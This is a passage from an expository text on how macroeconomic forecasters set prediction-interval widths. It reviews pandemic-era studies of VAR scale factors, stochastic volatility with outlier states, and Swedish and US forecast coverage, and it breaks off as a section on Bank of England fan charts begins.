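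Becker and colleagues also note that GDP errors were moderate after the extreme error of 2020, so intervals that hardly reacted to it were not much too narrow later. Inflation errors, however, were large in 2022. The IMF-based inflation intervals had been narrow to begin with, and their slow reaction was now a disadvantage. For inflation forecasts made in the spring of the previous year, their average score was 19.6, about twice that of the VAR's own density.

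The ranking method is slow to widen the interval because it ignores the two largest of the 11 errors. Annual data add only one error a year, so the interval can stay at its ordinary width even after two bad years in a row.

For inflation, the IMF-based intervals scored better only at the shortest horizon. This advantage may be partly due to the choice of outcome data. Over the full hold-out period, it disappeared when Becker and colleagues took outcomes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose data they had used to fit the benchmark models. As a better test, they have registered in advance how they will evaluate their forecasts from October 2024 onwards, and they plan to do so in 2029.

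### Forecasts of a fixed year: Germany and the United States

Many institutions repeatedly forecast growth for a given calendar year as the year approaches. These "fixed-event" forecasts become more accurate as the horizon shortens, so a single interval width cannot suit all of them, but there may be only a few past errors for each exact horizon. The German data in Krüger and Plett's *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2024) contain 1,307 forecasts by ten institutions at 525 different horizons, or about 2.5 errors per horizon.

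They solved this by estimating the spread of the errors as a smooth or steadily rising function of the horizon, so that the estimate for each horizon also uses errors from neighbouring horizons. One version assumes normal errors, another assumes only that errors are symmetric and tend to grow with the horizon, and a third drops the symmetry assumption. A fourth averages the other three. For a German GDP forecast made in mid-September, the symmetric version gives an 80 percent interval of ±0.3 percentage points for the current year and ±2.0 for the next.

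The 80 percent intervals covered 78 to 81 percent of outcomes for German GDP growth in 1991–2022. For the United States in 1981–2022, they covered 75 to 79 percent of outcomes for GDP growth and 72 to 79 percent for inflation. These results are not real-time, because Krüger and Plett forecast each year with methods fitted to all other years, including later ones. An interval for 2008 could therefore draw on errors from 2020.

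The intervals for 2020, fitted without that year's errors, did not contain the large GDP errors in both countries. GDP forecasts made before mid-March 2020 were far too high, while some made in the middle of the year were too low. Most US inflation errors for 2020 fell inside the intervals, but inflation did not surge until the following year. The GDP misses have little effect on average coverage, because missing every outcome in one year out of 32 lowers the average by only about 3 percentage points.

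The US data also include professional forecasters' own stated probabilities. The 80 percent intervals based on these probabilities covered 86 percent of outcomes for both variables, but they were much wider than the intervals built from past errors. For inflation they were about 75 percent wider, and their average interval score was worse, at 3.35 compared with 2.65 to 2.77. Over the period as a whole, using forecasters' stated uncertainty would therefore not have improved on using their past errors.

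### How quickly should the width react?

Whether a method ranks past errors or squares them matters most at the start of a crisis. Suppose a forecaster keeps the latest 40 quarterly errors, and ordinary errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The half-width of a 90 percent interval can be the 37th smallest absolute error, because 37/41 is about 90 percent, or 1.645 times the root mean squared error. A crisis then brings a run of errors of size 8. The table shows typical half-widths.

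| Crisis errors among the latest 40 | 37th smallest error | 1.645 × root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

The first three crisis errors rank 38th to 40th, so an ordinary error still sets the width. The fourth puts a crisis error in 37th place, and the interval jumps to the size of a crisis error after four misses. The squared-error interval widens by more than half after the first crisis error, but it would need 15 such errors to reach a half-width of 8.

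Neither interval narrows quickly afterwards. If the crisis lasts four quarters, the ranked interval stays at ±8 for 37 quarters after the fourth crisis error enters the window, until the first one leaves. During those nine years it would contain almost every ordinary outcome.

Although squaring gives large errors more weight, a single large miss widens the Federal Reserve's intervals only slightly because they are based on 20 annual errors. If the other 19 errors are of typical size, adding the 4.4-point GDP miss of 2020 raises the half-width from 1.6 to 1.8 points. The 3.2-point unemployment miss raises it from 0.8 to 1.1. Some forecasters deliberately prevent such jumps. Reifschneider and Tulip report that the European Central Bank excluded errors larger than two standard deviations, which keeps its intervals steady but leaves crises out of its error record.

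A short window has the opposite fault. Galvao (2021), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Macroeconomic Forecasting*, forecast each quarter's year-on-year UK GDP growth with the previous quarter's figure. The root mean squared error was 0.3 percentage points over the four quarters of 2019 and 11.4 over those of 2020. Setting the width from the previous year's errors would have given 90 percent intervals of about ±0.5 points for 2020 and ±19 for 2021. Galvao judged the estimate based on 2019 clearly too low for 2020, when second-quarter GDP was 21 percent below its level a year earlier, and thought the estimate based on 2020 might be too large for 2021.

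For this rule, even ±19 points was too narrow in one quarter. UK GDP was about 6 percent lower than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2021 and more than 20 percent higher in the second, because the second quarter was compared with the depth of the first lockdown. The no-change forecast therefore missed by more than 25 points. In a calmer year, an interval of ±19 points would have been almost useless to readers.

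Volatility models fitted to forecast errors estimate from the data how fast the interval width should change, and the Bank of England also draws on its policymakers' judgement. Becker and colleagues instead compared window lengths on their data up to 2012. Windows of four to six years gave clearly worse interval scores, especially at longer horizons, while lengthening the window from eight to 11 years made little difference. Their data included the financial crisis but no GDP errors as large as those of 2020.

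## A US vector autoregression in spring 2020

An extreme error affects only the width of an interval built from past forecast errors. In a VAR, an extreme observation also changes the coefficients and therefore the central forecast. US forecasters faced this problem in spring 2020, when the unemployment rate rose by 0.7 percentage points in March, about seven times its typical monthly change, and by about 10 points in April, to 14.7 percent.

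In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) compared treating the data for March, April and May as ordinary observations, dropping them, and keeping them while allowing for larger shocks. Their VAR has seven monthly series, which are the unemployment rate, employment, real consumer spending, real spending on services, and price indices for all consumer spending, for services, and for everything except food and energy. Each series depends on the previous 13 months of all seven, and the sample runs from December 1988 to May 2020.

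Each equation has 92 coefficients, including the constant, and only 365 months remain in the sample after the first 13 supply the starting lags. Lenza and Primiceri therefore use a Minnesota prior, which pulls each equation towards a random walk, where next month's value equals this month's plus a random shock. They estimate the strength of this pull from the data.

### One scale factor for all shocks

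The model is an ordinary VAR with one addition, the factor sₜ:

yₜ = C + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + B₁₃yₜ₋₁₃ + sₜεₜ

Here yₜ contains the seven series, C the constants and each B the coefficients for one lag. The shocks εₜ are normal with covariance matrix Σ. The factor sₜ is a single number that multiplies the standard deviation of all seven shocks. It equals 1 until February 2020 and takes a separate value in each of the next three months. After that it falls back towards 1. If s* is the value in May, then k months later

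sₜ = 1 + (s* − 1) × ρᵏ.

If sₜ is known, estimation is easy. Dividing the whole equation by sₜ gives

yₜ/sₜ = C/sₜ + B₁yₜ₋₁/sₜ + … + B₁₃yₜ₋₁₃/sₜ + εₜ.

Dividing each month's data by that month's factor, sₜ, gives the shocks the same variance every month, so standard methods work. This is equivalent to a regression that weights each month's squared errors by 1/sₜ². A month with a factor of 70 gets 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month.

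Lenza and Primiceri estimate the factors together with the rest of the model. The prior for each factor is loose, but it puts the probability of a value above 70 at only 1 in 70. Even so, the estimates are about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May.

The data contained no information about ρ, because the sample ended in May. The prior for ρ has a mode of 0.8, at which the excess of sₜ over 1 shrinks by 20 percent a month and halves about every three months. Typical volatility models instead use past data to estimate how much volatility can change, and Lenza and Primiceri doubted that such models could capture a jump this large.

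### What each treatment does to the estimates

All three treatments amount to a choice of sₜ.

| Treatment of March–May 2020 | Factors | Coefficients | Intervals for later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 1, 1, 1 | Explosive | Unusable |
| Dropped | Infinite | Sensible | Narrow |
| Rescaled | About 17, 70, 20 | Almost the same as when dropped | Wide at first, then narrower |

"Explosive" means that the estimated effects of a shock grow over time instead of dying out. A rough calculation shows how three months can cause this in a sample of 365. If the coefficients stayed at their old values, the squared errors for March, April and May would add up to about 17² + 70² + 20², or 5,589 times the ordinary variance. The other 362 months together would contribute 362. Least squares would therefore mainly fit the three pandemic months. In the actual estimates, the prior also constrained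 the coefficients much less, which left them freer to fit those months. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that VARs with constant variance often gave distorted forecasts after March 2020.

Treating the pandemic months as ordinary data would make the prediction intervals the wrong width even if the coefficients did not change. The average squared error in the calculation above is 16 times the ordinary variance, so the estimated standard deviation would be four times too large for a calm month. In April 2020, an interval four times the usual width would still have had only 8 percent coverage.

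### Coverage at the pre-pandemic width

Suppose a forecaster had the centre exactly right but kept the pre-pandemic width. The coverage formula given earlier, with d = 0 and k equal to the scale factor, gives how often a 90 percent interval for the next month would contain the outcome. These coverage rates are calculated from the scale factors and do not appear in Lenza and Primiceri's paper. The rows from June 2020 onwards assume ρ = 0.8 and a factor of 20 in May.

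| Month | Scale factor | Coverage of a nominal 90 percent interval, percent |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 17 | 8 |
| April 2020 | 70 | 2 |
| May 2020 | 20 | 7 |
| June 2020 (assumed) | 16 | 8 |
| September 2020 (assumed) | 9 | 15 |
| December 2020 (assumed) | 5 | 26 |
| June 2021 (assumed) | 2 | 58 |
| December 2021 (assumed) | 1.3 | 80 |

Each of the first three factors is estimated from only seven shocks, one per series. Even if the shocks were independent, the standard error of each factor would be about a quarter of its size. This imprecision hardly matters for April, because any factor between 50 and 90 gives coverage of 1 to 3 percent.

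A common factor also applies the same value to every series, even though some move more than others. In March the factor was 17, while unemployment moved by seven times its typical change. In April unemployment rose by about 100 times its typical change. Coverage for a particular series could therefore be higher or lower than in the table.

Cascaldi-Garcia (2022), in *Pandemic Priors*, objects to assuming that all shocks grow by the same factor and fade at the same rate, and instead adds a separate constant for each series in each month from March to August 2020. In a VAR estimated on data from 1975 to March 2022, these six months were about 1 percent of the sample, but treating them as ordinary data changed the forecasts even two years later. The ordinary VAR predicted that unemployment would start rising almost at once, while the VAR with the added constants predicted about eight months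 of decline first. Because a freely estimated constant fits its month almost exactly, this method is much like dropping the month. It keeps the pandemic months from distorting the coefficients but does not widen intervals for later shocks.

### Forecasts that took unemployment as given

Lenza and Primiceri then forecast the other series assuming that unemployment would follow the consensus of the June 2020 Blue Chip survey of economists, falling to 9 percent by the end of 2020 and 7 percent a year later. With rescaled shocks, the model predicted a slow recovery in employment and spending on services, and a faster rebound in total consumer spending. It also predicted that prices would dip briefly and return to trend.

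A VAR estimated on data up to February 2020 gave broadly similar central forecasts but narrower intervals, most visibly for consumer spending in the first few months. Lenza and Primiceri thought these intervals were presumably too narrow. The experiment did not measure coverage, only width, because the outcomes were still unknown. The extra width in the months after May depended partly on the prior for ρ.

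Taking unemployment as given leaves out an important source of error. Unemployment averaged 6.7 percent in the last quarter of 2020 and 4.2 percent a year later, so the Blue Chip path was two to three percentage points too high. An employment interval that treats this path as certain is too narrow for an unconditional forecast, even if the model is otherwise right.

### Why the conclusion became milder

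Lenza and Primiceri conclude in the 2020 abstract that disregarding the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the abstract of the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they write "may underestimate uncertainty" instead. Results for a later forecast date probably explain the change.

*Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent* (Ho 2021), a review of pandemic forecasting methods, reproduces these results from an updated version of the working paper. The update used actual unemployment up to September 2020 and Blue Chip forecasts after that. For forecasts made in June 2020, rescaling made the intervals much wider. Without rescaling, outcomes fell outside the 95 percent intervals or at their edge. For forecasts made in September, rescaling hardly changed the width. By then the estimated shock variance was closer to normal, and most of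 the remaining uncertainty came from the coefficients.

If the factor had declined as the prior's mode implied, it would still have been about 9 in September. The new data evidently pointed to a faster decline. Dropping the pandemic months was therefore a serious mistake for a forecast made in June but a minor one by September.

The June comparison is closer to a test of coverage than the original experiment was, but it uses only one forecast date and several related series. Some of the misses may also come from the Blue Chip path, which was too high after September.

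### The case for dropping the months

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, argue that excluding the worst months works well enough. They used a VAR they had published in 2015, with eight monthly series and three quarterly ones, including GDP. From April 2020 to August 2021 they posted new forecasts every month. They estimated the coefficients on data from 1964 to January 2020, but started each forecast from the latest figures.

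The model's first forecasts underestimated the downturn. At the end of April 2020, its median forecast for the second quarter was a 2.8 percent fall in GDP and unemployment of 5.2 percent. GDP actually fell by 9.4 percent, and unemployment averaged 13.1 percent. A month later, with April's data available, the model was too pessimistic, predicting that GDP would stay 15 to 20 percent below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13 percent. In the August 2021 data vintage, GDP had returned to its late 2019 level and unemployment had fallen below 6 percent.

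Carriero and colleagues point out that a month excluded from the estimation is still part of the forecast's starting point. The coefficients were estimated on decades of data in which shocks had long-lasting effects, so the model projected the effects of April's collapse far into the future.

From July 2020, the median forecasts were about as accurate as those of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Schorfheide and Song therefore recommend excluding March to June 2020 and including later months. They still call this approach promising in the journal version (Schorfheide and Song, 2024).

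Schorfheide and Song also compared interval widths for forecasts made in January and July 2021. The intervals were narrowest when the estimation sample ended in January 2020, slightly wider when they excluded only March to June 2020, and wider still when they treated every month as ordinary data. Lenza and Primiceri's method gave the widest intervals. Its estimated scale factor had declined too slowly, and Schorfheide and Song judged the resulting intervals for GDP unreasonably wide.

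This judgement comes from inspecting graphs, since 17 overlapping forecast dates were too few for summary statistics. Their own intervals also missed some outcomes. Unemployment fell faster than the July 2020 forecast predicted, dropping below its 90 percent interval. Consumer spending in the second quarter of 2021 was outside the December 2020 forecast's interval.

The speed of the decline is hard to estimate and varies with the data and the model. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) applied the same kind of scale factor to quarterly data and estimated ρ at about 0.98, though the decay is hard to estimate precisely from quarterly data. At that rate, the extra volatility would take more than eight years to halve.

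The interval score is a way to compare the two mistakes. Consider two 90 percent intervals, both assumed to have the right centre. One has ordinary width, and the other is five times as wide, the factor assumed for December 2020. The standard deviation of ordinary shocks is σ.

| Actual size of shocks | Expected score, ordinary width | Expected score, five times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1σ | 16.5σ |
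| Five times ordinary | 54σ | 21σ |

The wide interval has the better expected score if the chance of large shocks is above about 27 percent. A forecaster could reasonably have put the chance higher than that in June 2020 and much lower a year later. Schorfheide and Song's results for 2021 therefore do not show that wide intervals were a mistake in spring 2020.

### Which pandemic assumptions failed

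Ho checked several forecasting methods against data up to December 2020 and found that most of them assumed the recession would be more like earlier ones than it was. Lenza and Primiceri's model allows for larger shocks but assumes their effects last as long as before. Many layoffs in 2020 were temporary, and unemployment fell much faster than this assumption implied. The model's forecasts for employment and spending held up fairly well because they took unemployment as given. Ho expects that forecasts of unemployment itself would have been misleading.

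Giorgio Primiceri and Andrea Tambalotti modeled the pandemic as a separate shock but assumed it would spread through the economy like a mixture of ordinary shocks. The 95 percent intervals from their April 2020 forecasts did not contain the rapid rebound in unemployment and consumer spending. Ho argues that allowing for a shorter-lived shock, a possibility economists were already discussing, would have widened these intervals.

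Schorfheide and Song's forecasts erred mainly in the relationship between series. At the end of June 2020, their median forecast put second-quarter GDP 12 percent below its level in late 2019, close to the actual 10 percent. For investment, the median forecast was a 22 percent fall, and the top of the 90 percent interval (the 95 percent quantile) was a 16 percent fall. Investment fell by only 9 percent, which was outside the interval. Ho notes that economic theory predicts a smaller fall in investment when firms expect a recession to be short.

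Claudia Foroni, Massimiliano Marcellino and Dalibor Stevanović adjusted their forecasts by the errors their models had made during the financial crisis. They predicted that GDP would shrink at annualised rates of about 10 percent in the second quarter of 2020 and 5 percent in the third. GDP shrank at a rate of 33 percent in the second quarter and grew at a rate of 38 percent in the third.

The journal version of Ho's review, *Forecasting in the absence of precedent* (2022), adds a VAR whose parameters can change over time. In its estimates, the large jumps come mainly from higher volatility, and much less from changes in the type of shocks or in how they spread. This supports Lenza and Primiceri's choice to rescale the shocks.

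In a study that Ho discusses, Serena Ng found contrary evidence by adding COVID-19 cases and hospitalisations to a model of more than 100 economic and financial series. Volatility in 2020 then peaked at about the same level as in the recessions of 1973–74, 1981–82 and 2007–09. This suggests that part of the huge scale factor for April 2020 makes up for a missing variable. But Ng also lowered measured volatility by removing the initial jump in March 2020 from the data and subtracting separate averages for the periods before and after that month. Ng had data up to December 2020, whereas forecasters in the spring could not yet estimate how infections affected the economy. Even a model that included infections would therefore have needed wide intervals at that time.

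## Models that let volatility change: US and euro-area forecasts in the pandemic

Lenza and Primiceri specified in advance the month in which shocks became larger. Models with stochastic volatility don't need this date, because they let the size of shocks vary randomly over time and estimate it from the data. Carriero and colleagues note that VARs with stochastic volatility had forecast more accurately before the pandemic than VARs with constant shock variance. But in 2020, a few extreme months made the prediction intervals from the stochastic volatility models very wide for a long time.

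In the standard version, each series has its own shock variance λₜ, whose logarithm follows a random walk:

log λₜ = log λₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The step eₜ is normally distributed with mean zero, and the forecaster estimates its typical size along with the rest of the model. To produce a forecast, the forecaster simulates a path for the variance and then draws each month's shock using that month's variance. Because a random walk has no long-run level to return to, the median forecast of volatility (the standard deviation of the shocks) is the latest estimate, whether for next month or two years ahead.

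Suppose volatility is 1 and monthly changes in log variance have a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that volatility exceeds 1.28 next month is 5 percent, and the 90 percent interval is about ±1.7. A shock of size 10 falls far outside it. After that shock, the most likely value of volatility is about 1.9, and the next interval is roughly ±3. This interval covers 99.7 percent of outcomes if later shocks return to their ordinary size, but only 24 percent if they stay ten times as large.

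The interval also narrows slowly. In this example, the most likely volatility is still 1.4 after six months of ordinary shocks. In practice, a huge shock also raises the estimated size of the steps in volatility, so volatility can jump further than it does here.

### An outlier state for rare months

Carriero and colleagues separate one-month spikes in volatility from lasting changes. They multiply the volatility of each series by an outlier state, which equals 1 in normal months and, in rare months, a value drawn at random between 2 and 20. The draws are independent across months and series. The prior implies one outlier every four years in each series, and they update this frequency using the data. The estimated probability of an outlier ranges from about 0.3 percent a month for housing starts to 3.2 percent for real income.

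In the example above, a shock of size 10 is far more likely to come from an outlier month than from a lasting rise in volatility. The lasting part of volatility therefore stays near 1, and the next interval is close to its usual width. This is an improvement if the spike was a one-off. But if shocks stay ten times as large, the next interval covers only about 14 percent of outcomes, compared with 24 percent in the standard model. The model could instead let outliers persist from month to month, like the pandemic scale factors. Carriero and colleagues decided against this because short samples make it hard to tell persistent outliers from ordinary changes in volatility.

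Like other fat tails, an outlier state matters mainly for very large misses. It hardly widens a 90 percent interval in advance. With an outlier probability of one in 48 and the lasting part of volatility fixed at 1, the 90 percent interval widens from ±1.64 to ±1.73, while the 99 percent interval widens from ±2.6 to ±6.5.

A second version adds Student-t errors, which make moderately large shocks more common. Its prior implies a large outlier only once every ten years. The estimated degrees of freedom are 3 for about half of the series, which means very fat tails, and above 20 for six others, whose errors are close to normally distributed. Carriero and colleagues prefer this version for forecasting.

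They also tried treating extreme figures as missing. This variant flags any figure more than five interquartile ranges (the distance between the 25 and 75 percent quantiles) from the median of its series, and a standard stochastic volatility model replaces it with an estimate. This removes the extreme figure from the forecast's starting point, where the other versions keep it. However, the resulting intervals do not account for further outliers.

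### Interval widths in 2020

Carriero and colleagues fitted these models to 16 monthly US series from March 1959 to March 2021. The series cover income, spending, production, employment, wages, prices, housing and financial markets. In April 2020 payroll employment fell by about 15 percent, nearly 16 times the previous record for a single month. Real income rose by 12 percent, mainly because of government transfers.

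The models produced very different volatility estimates for April. The table shows the estimated volatility of payroll growth, in annualised percentage points, read approximately from the published results.

| Model | Volatility in April 2020 | Part carried into later months |
|---|---|---|
| Standard stochastic volatility | 60 | 60 |
| Outlier state and Student-t errors | 90 | at most 12 |
| Extreme figures treated as missing | 8 | 8 |

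With data up to September, the standard model's volatility estimate was still about 20. Its 68 percent intervals were correspondingly wide. For forecasts made with data up to March, April and June 2020, they were typically wider than those of the version with outliers and Student-t errors, and typically wider even than the inflated intervals of a VAR with constant variance.

Treating extreme figures as missing generally gave narrow intervals. The first version of the paper (2021) calls the resulting densities "strikingly tight". But in September and December 2020, this variant gave wider intervals for unemployment than the one with outliers and Student-t errors, probably because the rule for flagging outliers found none in unemployment, despite its record changes.

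The central forecasts also improved once volatility could change. With data up to April 2020, the constant-variance VAR predicted that payrolls would shrink at an annualised rate of 136 percent in May. The standard stochastic volatility model predicted a decline of 18 percent on the same basis, and the version with outliers and Student-t errors predicted 20 percent. Payrolls grew in May, so all three forecasts had the wrong sign.

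Carriero and colleagues consider the interval widths from the version with outliers and Student-t errors more reasonable, but they call this judgment subjective. They report no coverage rates for any of the models in the article, and they considered the pandemic sample too short to compare average forecast accuracy.

### Model fit and the 1975–2017 forecast test

Carriero and colleagues measured fit by taking the logarithm of the probability density each model assigned to the next month's actual figures and summing it over time. The table shows each model's total minus that of the standard stochastic volatility model. Higher numbers are better.

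| Period | Outlier state | Outlier state and Student-t errors | Extreme figures missing | Constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | 33 | 8 | 17 | −250 |
| 1985–2007 | −10 | −42 | −7 | −385 |
| 2008–2014 | 30 | 22 | −56 | −236 |
| March 2020–February 2021 | 233 | 225 | −740 | −8,167 |
| July 2020–February 2021 | −1 | 3 | −66 | −618 |

Nearly all of the outlier models' advantage in the pandemic came from March to June 2020. After that, they fitted about as well as the standard model. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, the standard model fitted best.

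This measure depends heavily on the tails, where the outlier state adds most of its probability. A model can gain hundreds of points in a few extreme months while outcomes fall outside its 90 percent intervals as often as before. The fit results therefore support the outlier state as a description of the data but are weak evidence about coverage at the 90 percent level.

The longer test compared the standard model with the version that has outliers and Student-t errors. Each month from January 1975 to December 2017, Carriero and colleagues re-estimated both models on all data since 1959 and forecast up to 24 months ahead. The central forecasts were about equally accurate. Carriero and colleagues judged the forecast densities with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a density is from the outcome. The version with outliers scored almost the same as the standard model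 at short horizons, up to 6 percent better at 12 months and up to 15 percent better at 24 months, depending on the series. The largest gain was for real income, the series with the most outliers.

Longer horizons probably benefit more because uncertainty about volatility accumulates in a random walk. In the example with steps of 0.3, the average shock variance nearly triples over two years even if nothing unusual happens. A model that attributes spikes to outliers can use smaller steps, so its long-range intervals widen less. The test used the April 2021 vintage throughout, so it leaves out the effect of data revisions.

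### Student-t errors and euro-area inflation

In *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models*, Bobeica and Hartwig (2021) used Student-t errors without stochastic volatility. Their quarterly VAR has seven series, including euro-area GDP, consumer prices and the oil price, with data starting in 1980. In each quarter, one random factor scales the shocks to all seven series. The factor is independent from quarter to quarter, so an extreme quarter does not make the next one more likely to be extreme.

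Adding data from the first three quarters of 2020 changed the coefficients of a VAR with normal errors, and therefore its inflation forecasts. Both stayed almost the same in a VAR with Student-t errors. Its estimated degrees of freedom fell from 4.3 to 3.3, making the tails somewhat fatter. If nothing else changes, this widens a 90 percent interval for the next quarter by about 9 percent and a 68 percent interval by about 4 percent. Bobeica and Hartwig also report that the bands widened, but so little that the change is hardly visible in their charts.

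Student-t errors can thus keep an extreme quarter from distorting the coefficients without widening the intervals much during the turbulence. Bobeica and Hartwig report no coverage rates for 2020. Because few outcomes were available, they judged the models by whether the forecasts stayed stable when the pandemic quarters entered the sample. This test is limited because stable forecasts can still be wrong. In late 2020, the model with Student-t errors predicted that inflation would return to just below 2 percent, but inflation rose far above that over the next two years.

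Bobeica and Hartwig also estimated Phillips curves, which predict inflation from the amount of slack in the economy. When they used a single equation, Student-t errors did not keep the estimates stable. In a simple version, the estimated effect of slack on inflation dropped from 0.089 to 0.059. Inflation was fairly calm in 2020, so the equation's errors were too small to reduce the weight of those quarters much, even though the measures of slack were extreme. In a VAR, the estimated effect hardly moved, from 0.085 to 0.084, because the extreme errors for slack reduced the weight of those quarters in both equations.

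The published version, *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for inflation modelling* (2023), concludes in its abstract that Student-t errors improve the forecasts, but that the sizeable gains in the pandemic came from adding information from outside the model.

### One volatility for all series, or one for each?

Carriero and colleagues give every series its own volatility and outliers. Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, instead studied models in which a common factor scales all shocks. One has Student-t errors, another has stochastic volatility, and a third has both. Hartwig used quarterly US data from late 1988 to early 2022 and compared these models with Lenza and Primiceri's in VARs with six and 20 series.

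In the model with both stochastic volatility and fat tails, the fat tails accounted for the pandemic almost entirely. Estimated stochastic volatility stayed nearly flat through 2020, so the model treated the pandemic as a rare event rather than a lasting rise in volatility. This model also fitted the data best. In the model with stochastic volatility alone, estimated volatility jumped in the second quarter of 2020 and stayed high for a long time.

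The number of series mattered as much as the error distribution. In forecasts starting in 2021, the six-series versions of the stochastic volatility model and of Lenza and Primiceri's model gave extremely wide intervals. With 20 series, their intervals were about as wide as those of the models with Student-t errors. A common volatility reflects the errors of all series, and many of the added series soon returned to normal, which brought the volatility down sooner.

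The models that allowed for larger shocks produced about equally accurate central forecasts for early 2020 to early 2022. For unemployment one quarter ahead, all four 20-series models of this kind had a root mean squared error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the constant-variance VAR. Hartwig calls this short evaluation suggestive, and it does not measure interval coverage.

Sharing one volatility across all series makes estimation faster. It also avoids a problem with separate volatilities, which can make the results depend on the order in which the series enter the model. Carriero and colleagues tested 640 random orderings of their 16 series and found that order had only small effects on the forecast densities. They also tried a common outlier state, which identified outliers only from March to June 2020 and had no advantage over separate outlier states. It could not capture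 events that affected a single series, such as the production rebound after the 1959 steel strike.

Hartwig also found that extreme data can distort a VAR through its prior. Forecasters usually scale the Minnesota prior by the size of each series' past errors in a simple autoregression. Including pandemic data made this measure 6.5 times larger for employment, which tightened the prior on the related coefficients by a factor of about 42. The tighter prior helped forecasts of real activity early in the pandemic, but it kept the 20-series VAR from picking up the rise in inflation in 2021. Hartwig suggests a median-based measure, which a few extreme quarters barely affect.

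### Changing volatility around an institution's own forecast

Many institutions want intervals around a forecast that includes judgement, not around a VAR's forecast. Stochastic volatility does not directly fit their past forecast errors, because errors at different horizons overlap. Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2018), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, solve this by splitting each error into the revisions that led up to it and a final nowcast error. A nowcast is a forecast for the current quarter, whose official figure is not out yet. For a forecast made two quarters ahead,

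error = (outcome − nowcast) + (nowcast − forecast one quarter ahead) + (forecast one quarter ahead − forecast two quarters ahead).

If forecasters use all available information, they cannot predict their own revisions. The three parts are then uncorrelated, so the variance of the error is the sum of their variances. For example, if the parts have standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the error has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the 90 percent interval is ±1.2. If a crisis triples the volatility of all three parts, the interval becomes ±3.5.

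Each forecast round provides the latest nowcast error and a revision to the forecast for each later quarter. Clark and colleagues fit a stochastic volatility model to these errors and revisions, so the interval can widen as soon as forecasters make large revisions, before anyone knows how wrong the old forecasts were. An extended version allows for revisions that are partly predictable.

They tested the method on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, with data from 1969 for GDP growth and unemployment. Volatility fell in the calm decades after the mid-1980s and rose temporarily in each recession. The method had better coverage and density scores than intervals based on a moving window of past errors, which is close to the Federal Reserve's method. The data end in 2017, so the test does not include the pandemic.

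*Time-Varying Macroeconomic Forecast Uncertainty* (Ankargren, 2020) applied the method to forecasts by Sweden's National Institute of Economic Research. The institute's quarterly forecasts go back only to 2002, so Ankargren let one common factor drive the volatility of the nowcast errors and all the revisions. He compared this model with methods that fit a normal or a Student-t distribution with constant variance to past forecast errors.

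For GDP growth in 2014–2019, the intervals from all three methods were too wide on average. With one exception, the 90 percent intervals contained every outcome. This is only weak evidence that they were too wide, since correct 90 percent intervals would contain all of 24 independent outcomes about 8 percent of the time. The intervals with changing volatility came closest to nominal coverage for GDP growth, and usually did for unemployment. At the 90 percent level, they also had the best interval scores for GDP growth at every horizon. For unemployment, all three methods scored about the same for the current and next quarter, and changing volatility did better at longer horizons. These gains come from a calm period in which the main fault was that intervals were too wide, so they do not show whether the method prevents under-coverage in a crisis.

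### The Swedish forecasts of 2020

The pandemic gave the method a harder test. The table shows the institute's forecasts for the second quarter of 2020.

| Forecast date | GDP growth over the quarter, percent | Unemployment rate, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2019 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 April 2020 | −6.3 | 8.9 |
| 29 April 2020 | −11.2 | 11.5 |
| 17 June 2020 | −9.5 | 8.8 |

The revision of 6.5 points on 1 April greatly widened the 90 percent interval for GDP growth, which ran from about −11 to −1 percent. The first official figures, a fall of more than 8 percent, were inside it. The constant-variance interval was so narrow that it is barely visible in Ankargren's chart. For all three forecasts made during the pandemic, the density with changing volatility gave the GDP outcome a higher probability than the constant-variance normal density did.

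The results for unemployment were mixed. The constant-variance density scored better for the forecasts of 1 April and 17 June, which turned out to be fairly accurate. The forecast of 29 April was too high by more than seven of the constant-variance method's standard deviations. Four forecasts for one quarter are too few to estimate coverage, but they show how the extra width worsens the score when the central forecast is accurate and improves it when the forecast is far off.

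Other institutions had no such method. In June 2020 the European Central Bank left out its usual ranges, explaining that past projection errors would not reliably indicate the current uncertainty. Sweden's central bank had published two scenarios in April instead of a single forecast.

### Why the first miss remains

None of these models gave wide intervals before the pandemic. In January 2020, the US models with constant variance, with stochastic volatility and with outlier states produced similar densities for most series. The Swedish densities of December 2019 were narrower than the constant-variance ones, because the preceding years had been calm.

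Letting volatility change can therefore make the first miss more likely. If a model estimates volatility at 70 percent of its long-run average and shocks then return to average size, its 90 percent intervals cover only 75 percent of outcomes.

Revisions shorten the delay but do not remove it. The Swedish interval widened on 1 April 2020, months before the official second-quarter figures came out, but only after the institute's forecasters had recognised the crisis and cut their forecast.

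## Inflation forecasts in the surge of 2021–23

The forecast errors of spring 2020 were sudden, and many series swung back within months. The inflation errors developed more slowly. From 2021, inflation rose above the forecasts of one central bank after another and stayed above them for well over a year. In the coverage formula, the main fault was a mean error (d) rather than a larger spread (k), and forecasters took several quarters to correct it.

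The Bank of England's fan charts show under-coverage clearly because they give a full probability distribution for inflation, and the UK statistics office does not revise consumer price inflation. The office does revise GDP, so the Bank's GDP fan chart has to cover past quarters too.

### How the committee set the centre, width and skew

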